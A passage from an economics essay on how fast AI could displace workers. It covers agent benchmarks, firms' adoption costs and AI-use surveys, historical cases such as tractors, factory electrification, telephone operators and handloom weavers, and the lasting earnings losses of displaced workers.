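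The bathroom example also shows the risk of using AI to grade this work. When the Center for AI Safety replaced human graders with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, when the true figure was 6.3 per cent. It ranked the models almost correctly, but an agent needs to be able to use the software to inspect what another agent made with it.

METR's time horizon does not apply to freelance work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A 12-hour horizon on software is therefore weak evidence that AI can do a 12-hour job in another occupation.

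The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, because it failed at five out of six. With the same limit and Fable 5.2's success rate, the figure would be about $360, which is below the projects' average price of about $580 but above their median price of $200. Someone would also have to check the deliverables to find the good ones.

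### Physical work

Robots have long worked on assembly lines, but most warehouses, kitchens and building sites are less orderly. Developers hope humanoid robots will be able to work in such places, and carmakers including Mercedes-Benz and BMW have tested them in their factories for jobs such as moving parts. Reliability matters here as much as in office work. A robot that handles 95 per cent of parts correctly would mishandle 50 in a shift of 1,000, so a person would have to stay close by.

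General language models can now control robots, at least in simulation. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, compared with 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Simulations leave out some of the mess of real workplaces, such as spilled oil. AI still seems much less capable at physical work than at office work, but a year or two earlier few people would have expected a chatbot to move a robot's arms at all.

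### Clean tests and messy jobs

The main objection to all these tests is that their tasks are tidier than real work. Real tasks often lack context, so the worker has to know what the client disliked last time, which colleague to ask, and whether the job is worth doing. Someone also has to check the result, which can take as long as doing the task. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to rise along with AI's usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. Checking is a problem even in software, where tests are easiest to write. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic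 tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

AI companies now publish some data on their own use of agents, which helps to test the objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. The company's follow-up two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, takes its title from the unevenness of what agents can do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished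 model.

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' figures to dispute the forecasts. Extrapolations of METR's trend imply that the best model of September 2026 could finish tasks of 26.7 hours 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

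Some of this gap is easy to explain. Naam's target is an extrapolation, which METR did not measure. OpenAI's researchers also give their agents some tasks that may be impossible, such as making a bad idea work, whereas a person has finished most of METR's tasks. And they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. Still, a thirtyfold gap is too large to dismiss, and converting a time horizon directly into a number of jobs will give the wrong answer.

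The field data also suggest that at least some benchmark gains carry over to real work. AI completed nearly half of a set of messy tasks lasting several hours, far more than any model could have done in 2024, and OpenAI's agents have been succeeding more often on harder work. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, though METR had to redact much of the evidence.

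Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied ordinary occupations rather than AI laboratories, which are full of programmers who know exactly how to use the tools. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 judgements of AI's work from people with experience in those jobs. They tested whether AI's abilities arrive as crashing waves, which suddenly cover a narrow set of tasks, or as a rising tide, which lifts performance gradually on many tasks at once, and found little sign of waves.

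When AI improves gradually across many tasks, workers get some warning, because a model that does a task badly this year will usually do it a little better next year before it does it well. But the improvement also reaches many occupations at once, so a translator who loses work to a language model will find that the model is improving at other jobs that consist mainly of text too.

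## How quickly do employers adopt what machines can do?

A model that can translate a contract doesn't displace translators until clients decide to use it. Employers will normally adopt a machine only if it costs less than the people it replaces, including the cost of everything needed to make it work in their own office or factory. Benchmark scores don't measure most of these additional costs.

### The cost test

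Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, calculate how much a hypothetical bakery would save by using computer vision, which is software that interprets images. The bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients for spoilage. A camera with a trained model could do this instead, which would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,400 a year.

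For the cost of the system, Svanberg and colleagues use a real project that took six months. It cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They assume that a system lasts five years and that money loses 5 per cent of its value for each year a firm has to wait for it, so a dollar a year for five years is worth about $4.55 today. On these assumptions:

- the saving is worth $14,400 × 4.55, or about $65,000
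- the system costs $1,765,000 + $242,840 × 4.55, or about $2.87 million

The system costs 44 times what it saves, even before the bakery pays for pictures of bad flour to train it. On wage savings alone, it would be worthwhile only for a company with about 220 bakers. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the system frees only 6 per cent of each baker's time, about half an hour a day, and the bakery cannot dismiss part of a baker. It gains only if each baker has something useful to do with that time.

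In the United States, 36 per cent of jobs include at least one task that computer vision could do, and these tasks account for 1.6 per cent of all pay. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at the prices of the time, firms would gain from automating tasks that make up only 23 per cent of that pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, would gain from automating less than a tenth of its vision work.

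Falling prices make automation worthwhile for more firms, but slowly. If the whole cost of the system halved every year while wages stayed the same, the five-baker bakery would break even after about five and a half years. If the cost fell by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 36 years. Even in Svanberg and colleagues' "bare-bones" scenario, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, firms would automate work accounting for only 49 per cent of the exposed pay. Tasks and firms vary hugely in size, so each halving of the price extends automation only to slightly smaller ones. This spreads adoption over years even when the capability becomes available all at once.

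Sharing a system between firms makes far more difference than cheaper computing. If one supplier sold the same inspection system to a thousand small bakeries, each one's share of the $2.87 million would be under $3,000. A follow-up paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If each firm has to build its own system, 10.8 per cent of the exposed pay is worth automating, most of it only in part. The figure rises to 96.7 per cent if one system serves a whole industry group.

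Li and colleagues attribute partial automation to the cost of accuracy, which rises steeply as accuracy nears perfection. In their model, a modest system that only has to tell two things apart, such as sound and damaged parts, replaces 80 per cent of the human work. With 500 categories it replaces 35 per cent, and a much bigger system replaces 75 per cent. They conclude that people will often keep sharing tasks with AI in the long run. Their figures support this less well if firms share systems, because with one system for the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for 95.8 per cent of the exposed pay.

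That last figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would mean persuading thousands of firms to buy the same product. Svanberg and colleagues point out that firms may refuse to hand over the data a shared system needs, and that a model for finding broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound scans.

### Costs outside the machine

Liability and legal requirements can slow adoption for reasons that have little to do with the system's price. A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for it, and a hospital that let software sign instead would have to carry that risk itself. The law may also require a person, or assume one is present, as Aurora found with the rules on warning triangles for its driverless trucks.

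Another obstacle is the part of the job that the machine cannot do. If software takes over 60 per cent of an insurance clerk's work, the clerk can handle at most two and a half times as many claims, however fast the software becomes. If the remaining work requires someone to be at the desk all day, the employer may save nothing.

Early farm tractors could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so farmers who grew those crops had to keep their horses. Tractors that could do both came on sale in the mid-1920s. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in 2014 that most farmers who waited had good reason to, because tractors kept improving and horses became more expensive than tractors only when farm wages rose.

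### Electric factories and cash machines

The best-known example of slow adoption is electricity in factories. The light bulb dates from 1879, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Its figures come from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had still done so little for productivity.

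A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Managers had to put machines where the shafts were, whatever the order of the work. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept this arrangement and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor and line up the machines in the order of production. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the change to between 1880 and 1930. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated only after the First World War, about forty years after the light bulb.

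Cash machines spread slowly. Barclays installed the first one in London in 1967, and the first American one followed in 1969. Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* reports about 100,000 in the United States in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010. The number of American bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, and banks opened more branches and had tellers sell loans and credit cards. Teller numbers have since fallen below 400,000 as customers took to banking by phone, which, unlike the cash machine, removed much of the reason to visit a branch.

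These examples are famous partly because they were slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses a broader sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster than old ones. *How do new technologies diffuse* extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average of 41 years. Both averages include many poor countries, so they are a weak guide to how quickly American offices will adopt a technology.

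### How far AI has spread

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has reached workers much faster than that. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults several times a year and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. They found that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Firms had to buy a computer for every desk, but workers can use generative AI on the computers they already have.

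Estimates of AI use differ so much that one can support almost any view by choosing among them:

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI (executives' survey) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | Late 2026 | 25.0% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
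| Working hours spent using generative AI (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Working hours that generative AI saves (Harvard University) | August 2026 | 2.1% |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes most of the gap between the first and third rows to firm size. Businesses with 250 or more staff make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they use AI most. A survey that weights every firm equally will therefore find much less AI use than one that weights firms by number of employees.

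The last two rows come closest to measuring how much work has changed. If users work average hours, each uses generative AI for about five hours of a 40-hour week and saves about two.

The Census Bureau has the longest series on businesses' use of AI, but it has changed its question twice. It first asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and the share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent. The latest figure is 25.0 per cent, and 28.2 per cent of businesses expect to be using AI within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share therefore grew by about seven percentage points over the last year, but even that comparison is inexact because, since October 2026, the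 survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

The share of workers using generative AI probably hardly grew between November 2025 and August 2026, but frequent use increased. The Harvard tracker had 40.7 per cent of workers using generative AI for their jobs in November. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 45.2 per cent for May, but the figure was back to 40.5 in August, and a fall that size is probably survey noise. Gallup's share of daily users at work doubled from 8 per cent in mid-2025. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 to 19 per cent between March and August 2026. People who already used AI seem to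 be relying on it more, while fewer new people are starting.

### Using AI and reorganising around it

Much of the use of generative AI resembles putting a big electric motor in an old steam factory without changing the layout. Someone drafts an email or summarises a report faster, then passes it to the same colleagues in the same order as before. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it. People in the same job with access to similar tools are making different choices about using them, so what the technology can do is not the only limit on adoption.

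*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures AI use by firms separately from use by their employees. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, while employees at 23 per cent of firms used it for their own tasks, sometimes without any decision by the firm. Among firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks.

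Only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI across more functions and invested more in it. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, the number of tasks employees did with AI made no significant difference. This is a correlation, and firms already planning cuts may also invest more in AI, but the pattern fits the history of electrification. If it holds, the number of firms that have rebuilt a process around AI is a better guide to displacement than the number of people using chatbots.

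Few firms seem to have had much success with AI so far. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, which would be easy to absorb.

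### Do software agents shorten the delay?

People who expect a fast transition say that these histories no longer apply. They argue that electrifying a factory required a new building and buying a tractor required capital, while a software agent needs an account and a password. Millions of firms share the developer's fixed cost, and Li and colleagues find that nearly all the exposed work is worth automating under those conditions. A general model also needs much less customisation for each firm than the specialised systems of 2024. If an agent can use the same programs as a clerk, the employer may not have to integrate it with them.

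The first stage of adoption has been faster for AI than it was for electric motors. A quarter of American businesses report using AI about four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas factories got less than 5 per cent of their power from electric motors two decades after the light bulb.

New buildings were only part of the delay in the factories. Owners also had to find a better way of arranging production by trial and error. Similarly, a firm that wants agents to process its invoices has to decide which records they may open, who checks their work and who is responsible for a wrong payment. It also has to write down the exceptions that its staff know from memory. The dictation software of 1997 needed no new buildings, but it still took decades to become useful to most people. Svanberg and colleagues simulated how quickly shared vision systems might spread, and found that firms would automate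 much of the exposed work within a decade if each system's market grew by 20 per cent a year, but would take several decades if it grew by 5 per cent.

Unlike dictation software, agents may be able to do some of the reorganising themselves, by mapping how invoices move through the company or writing the code that connects two systems. Nobody has good measurements of how much time this saves. New firms could also avoid the need to reorganise. An accountancy practice that starts with agents has no old routines to change, and if it takes clients from older practices, the older ones will lose staff without having adopted anything. Allen notes that younger firms are already the more active users.

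On present evidence, employers start using AI tools quickly but are slow to reorganise work around them. The second premise of the claim about speed, that adoption follows capability closely, requires reorganisation to be quick as well. Reorganisation could speed up suddenly, because workers already have the tools and what remains is mostly a decision by managers. If managers put that decision off until business is slow, as they may have done with routine jobs, a few years of little change will be a poor guide to what happens in the next recession.

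## Did labour markets absorb earlier waves of automation?

In the American economy as a whole, new jobs have so far replaced those taken over by machines. Autor reports that the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of farm machinery and other technology. The share is even lower today.

The American workforce grew roughly fivefold over that century, so the number of farm workers fell by about three-quarters, or 1.4 per cent a year. Attrition alone can produce a decline of that speed, provided that some farmers' children choose other work. But the decline was uneven. Between 1947 and 1970, the number of people working in agriculture fell from 7.9 million to 3.5 million, or about 3.5 per cent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In those years machines took over cotton picking in the South, and millions of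 people left the region's farms for the cities.

Despite these losses, the share of adults with a job rose from 56.6 per cent in 1948 to 64.4 per cent in 2000. It has since slipped to around 60 per cent, largely because the population has aged. Unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle but had no long-run upward trend. Women account for the whole increase in the employment rate up to 2000. The share of men in work fell from about 84 to 72 per cent, partly because they studied for longer and retired earlier.

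Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average worker's income in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people preferred to work more and buy more, which is the main reason demand for labour kept up.

### The commission of the 1960s

Americans had much the same argument about speed sixty years ago. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income. Johnson set up a national commission on automation the same year.

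The commission reported in 1966 that output per hour in the private economy had risen by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 per cent before, but that much of the acceleration was on farms. It concluded that unemployment depended far more on total demand for goods and services than on machines, and wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Heilbroner had written the year before that machines were gradually making human labour itself redundant.

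The next few years supported the commission's view. Unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. But a large tax cut and the Vietnam War had raised demand, so the decade shows only that a booming economy could absorb automation at the pace of the 1960s. To deal with the disruption, the commission recommended a guaranteed minimum income, public jobs for people nobody else would hire, and two years of free college. Congress did not enact the guaranteed income or the public jobs.

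### The arithmetic of labour demand

The three effects that Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish (displacement, productivity and reinstatement) can be put in symbols. Call the average wage W, the number of workers L, the value they and the machines produce Y, and labour's share of that value s. Total pay is then

W × L = Y × s

Now line up all the tasks in the economy from the simplest to the most complex, on a scale from N − 1 to N. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share is the length of the stretch that people do:

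s = N − I

Automation raises I. New tasks raise N, and because the scale always has length 1, the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom. For small changes, the percentage change in total pay is

change in labour demand = ΔY/Y − ΔI/s + ΔN/s

ΔY/Y is the productivity effect, ΔI/s the displacement effect and ΔN/s the reinstatement effect. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40, so labour's share, s, is 60 per cent. If automation raises I to 0.43, it reduces labour demand by 0.03/0.60, or 5 per cent. New tasks that raise N to 1.02 add 3.3 per cent. If output also rises by 4 per cent, labour demand grows by 2.3 per cent. Without the new tasks, it would have shrunk by 1 per cent.

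The full model also accounts for shifts between industries that use more or less labour and for changes in the relative price of labour and machines. Both effects have been small since 1947, but shifts between industries mattered a great deal when American farming first mechanised. Between 1850 and 1870 labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Agriculture was about a third of the economy, so this could have hurt workers badly. But activity moved into industry, where labour's share was much higher and rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890.

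Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each effect for the United States, as a percentage of total pay per head of population:

| Effect on labour demand, per cent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the four decades after the Second World War, machines steadily took over tasks from workers, and new tasks almost exactly made up for the loss. After 1987, this displacement sped up by nearly half, while the creation of new tasks slowed by a quarter. In manufacturing, displacement cut labour demand by about 30 per cent in total. Pay per head has hardly grown since 2000.

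These figures support part of the claim that automation is outrunning workers, but slower productivity growth reduced growth in labour demand more than faster automation did. Growth in labour demand fell by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Slower productivity growth accounts for almost 0.9 of a point, and the changed balance between displacement and reinstatement for about a third of a point. If machines had been taking over work quickly because they were so good, productivity should have grown faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that many recent machines were mediocre, and mention automated customer service, which replaced staff but did not work very well.

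Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in labour's share of each industry's income. They count any fall beyond what wages and machine prices can explain as displacement, and any such rise as reinstatement. Anything else that lowers labour's share, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices, may therefore be counted as automation. They did find more displacement in industries with more robots and more routine jobs, and more reinstatement in industries with more new occupations. Both effects are probably larger than the table shows, because automation and new tasks cancel out in the estimates when they occur in the same industry within five years.

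### Work that did not exist in 1940

Researchers can also look for new tasks directly in census records. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910. The Census Bureau classifies such answers using an index of job titles, and adds a title once enough people report it. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

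*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index, discarded titles that were only rewordings, and estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work. MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* gives 85 per cent for health service workers such as care aides.

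The 60 per cent figure is probably too high. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and his co-authors assumed that workers were spread evenly across an occupation's titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) used what individual workers wrote on their survey forms. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held titles added since 1970, while the older method gives about a third. Many titles are also new specialities within old kinds of work. For example, "technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000, but people had painted other people's nails long before then.

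In the 2024 study, Autor and his co-authors also tested whether new work has kept pace with automation. They compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of its tasks and one of its output. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, as a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine did, and as augmentation if it resembled the output, as a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails did. Augmentation here means technology that makes workers' output better or more varied. Occupations with 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation grew 0.36 per cent more over a decade, and those with 10 per cent more exposure to automation grew 0.42 per cent less. New job titles appeared where augmentation was strong, but automation did not produce them.

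Automation appears to have reduced employment more after 1980 than before, while augmentation's positive effect did not grow. In a summary of the study, Salomons says this "tentatively suggests" that automation may be outpacing augmentation. The caution is justified, because the increase in automation's effect is clear only in simple comparisons between occupations. In the estimates that try to isolate cause and effect, the negative effect nearly doubles, but the estimate for 1940 to 1980 is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

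New work also does less than it once did for the people who most need it. Before 1980, much of it was middle-paid factory and clerical work. Since then, college graduates have mostly got new professional jobs, while people without degrees have got new jobs in low-paid services, as the decline of routine work would suggest. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new job titles, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. A typist who loses her job at 58 may therefore gain little even when the labour market is creating plenty of new work.

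### England's long wait

England industrialised first, and its workers may have waited longest to benefit. In a 2009 article, the economic historian Robert Allen named this delay "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

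Historians dispute when the pause ended. Allen relied on a wage series that Charles Feinstein published in 1998. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would end the pause around 1820. Gregory Clark's series for building workers shows real wages rising from about 1800. The estimates differ mainly because historians disagree about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing. The pause lasted longer than a working life by Allen's dating, and about as long as one by Lindert and Williamson's.

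Economic historians also dispute the cause of the pause in wage growth. Allen thinks the gains went to profits because industry needed a great deal of new capital. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labour's share of national income hardly changed. On his account, wages kept up with the value of what workers made, but food and other things they bought rose in price relative to what they made, and productivity grew too slowly to raise living standards much. If Crafts is right, the pause is weak evidence about the effects of automation. It still shows that average wages can stay nearly flat for decades during a period of major invention.

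The handloom weavers are a much clearer case, because one machine took over their work. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which created jobs for weavers, who still worked by hand and were well paid. Allen argues that their high pay made it worthwhile to develop the power loom, which could weave with far less labour.

The usual estimates put the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain at about 240,000 in 1820 and still 240,000 in 1830, when there were already more than 55,000 power looms. But weavers' earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to just over 6 in 1830. By 1850 only about 43,000 weavers were left, a fall of about 8 per cent a year over two decades. That is twice the rate that attrition alone would produce if it removed 4 per cent of workers a year.

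Weavers' pay fell first, and their employment fell much later. Many stayed in the trade at a third of their old earnings because they had few other options. Mill owners hired mostly women and young people for the power looms, so a weaver's daughter might find work in a mill that would not hire her father. Mokyr and his co-authors describe this adjustment as a one-generation affair.

### The telephone operators

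Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 this was among the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. It then began replacing operators with mechanical switches that let customers dial for themselves. It converted cities on different dates, usually switching a whole city at once.

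Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used those dates to compare 2,846 towns and small cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent. About 2 per cent of young working women had been operators. Because most operators stayed only a few years, the switch may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 per cent of young working women.

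Yet young women in these cities were just as likely to be working afterwards. More of them became secretaries and typists, and some took worse-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages fell or that young women pushed other groups out of jobs. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that firms found uses for workers who had become easier to hire. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and in those hit hard by the Depression, job losses tended to exceed new openings.

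The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them to the next census, using family trees to trace those who had married and changed their names. They compared these operators with similar women in the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, the operators were less likely to be working at all, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older operators were especially likely to stop working.

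The replacement of telephone operators is the best evidence that a local economy can absorb a sudden loss of jobs within about a decade, and that the people who lose those jobs may still not recover. But the shock was fairly mild, because the machine replaced only one occupation and could not do other work such as typing or waiting tables. The national change was also slow. AT&T took nearly a century to finish automating its operators' work with a technology that dated from the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

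### People and horses

Leontief compared workers to horses, which did lose nearly all their work. American farms and towns had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors, lorries and cars did their work better, and no new industry needed the animals, so only about 3 million were left by 1960.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that people can move on to new and more complex tasks, which explains the history well. Farm workers' children became machinists and clerks, and people who would once have become telephone operators became typists.

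People will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning one at which they are least bad compared with machines, but this does not determine what the task will pay. Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. As in the 2003 model of routine work, the cost of the machine caps the wage, however many jobs there are. Unlike horses, people can vote and own the machines, which may keep them out of poverty without giving them work.

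The reply that people can learn new tasks therefore depends on machines being unable to do those tasks, and it is weaker for AI than it was for tractors. In the symbols above, new tasks help workers because N rises while I stays the same. If machines can do a new task as soon as it appears, I rises with N and the reinstatement effect disappears. A mechanical switch could not type, but a general AI model may be able to do the other office work that a displaced translator turns to.

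Only about a third of Americans in job titles added since 1970 work in ones that came from new technology. The rest are in jobs such as conference planner or mental health aide, which grew out of changing tastes, higher incomes and an ageing population. Some of these jobs require physical work, and in others customers may prefer a person, so this kind of work could go on absorbing people even if AI became very good at office tasks. But it pays only about 1 per cent more than similar older work, while new work that comes from technology pays nearly 4 per cent more.

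The past is also a poor guide to how fast new tasks can appear. In the post-war estimates, reinstatement never added as much as half a per cent a year to labour demand. Labour's share of industrial income rose at a similar rate in the late nineteenth century, about 0.4 per cent a year. If AI raised displacement from 0.7 to 3 per cent a year and new tasks appeared as fast as they did after the war, output per head would have to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year to stop total pay per head from falling. That is slightly faster than in the post-war boom.

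## How quickly do displaced workers recover?

After AT&T replaced its telephone operators, later generations of young women found other work, but many of the operators never recovered. Economists can now follow displaced workers through tax and social security records for twenty years or more. These studies are the best evidence on how fast labour can adjust and whether governments can speed it up.

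### Measuring the loss

Economists call workers displaced when they lose a long-held job because their employer is shrinking or closing. Pay would have changed even without the layoff, so the loss is measured against the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose a machinist earned $40,000 before a layoff and earns $30,000 three years later, while similar machinists who kept their jobs went from $40,000 to $42,000. The layoff costs him $12,000 a year, or 30 per cent of his old pay.

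Firms that dismiss one or two people may pick their weakest workers, whose pay would have lagged anyway. Researchers therefore study mass layoffs, in which individual performance matters much less. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American social security records from 1974 to 2008. They looked at men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and who left when it cut its workforce by at least 30 per cent. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers for that year and the next two.

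This comparison group leaves out everyone who quit or lost a job in a smaller layoff, so its members had unusually secure jobs, and that could exaggerate the losses. But the estimates are similar with other comparison groups and other definitions of a mass layoff.

### Layoffs in good times and bad

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) set the pattern for later studies. It followed long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. They lost more than half their earnings at first, and their long-run losses averaged 25 per cent a year. Their pay began to fall before the layoff, and the size of the loss depended much more on the local labour market and the worker's old industry than on age or sex.

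Pennsylvania was in a deep slump at the time, so Davis and von Wachter compared layoffs across the business cycle. Men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25 per cent less in the first year and still earned about 10 per cent less ten to twenty years later. Those laid off in a recession earned 39 per cent less in the first year and 15 to 20 per cent less in the second decade.

Davis and von Wachter added up the lost earnings over twenty years, discounted at 5 per cent a year. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those who lost their jobs when it was above 8 per cent. For a man who had earned $40,000 a year, these losses come to $56,000 and $112,000.

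These figures matter for automation because, as Jaimovich and Siu found, American employers made most of their cuts to routine jobs during recessions. The figures also suggest that displaced workers recover more slowly when many others are looking for work. This evidence is indirect, because recessions also reduce spending, whereas a burst of automation in a healthy economy need not.

Recovery looks similarly slow in later recessions. Between 2007 and 2009, 6.9 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years. Only 49 per cent of them were working in January 2010, and more than a third of those had taken a pay cut of at least 20 per cent. In Washington state, workers who lost their jobs in that recession were still earning 16 per cent less than comparable workers five years later.

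Layoffs do lasting damage mainly to people who lose a job they have held for years, because much of what they know is useful only to their old employer or in their old occupation. Most layoffs do far less harm. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter around 2011. Many of these workers had not been in the job long and soon found another.

### When the cause is automation

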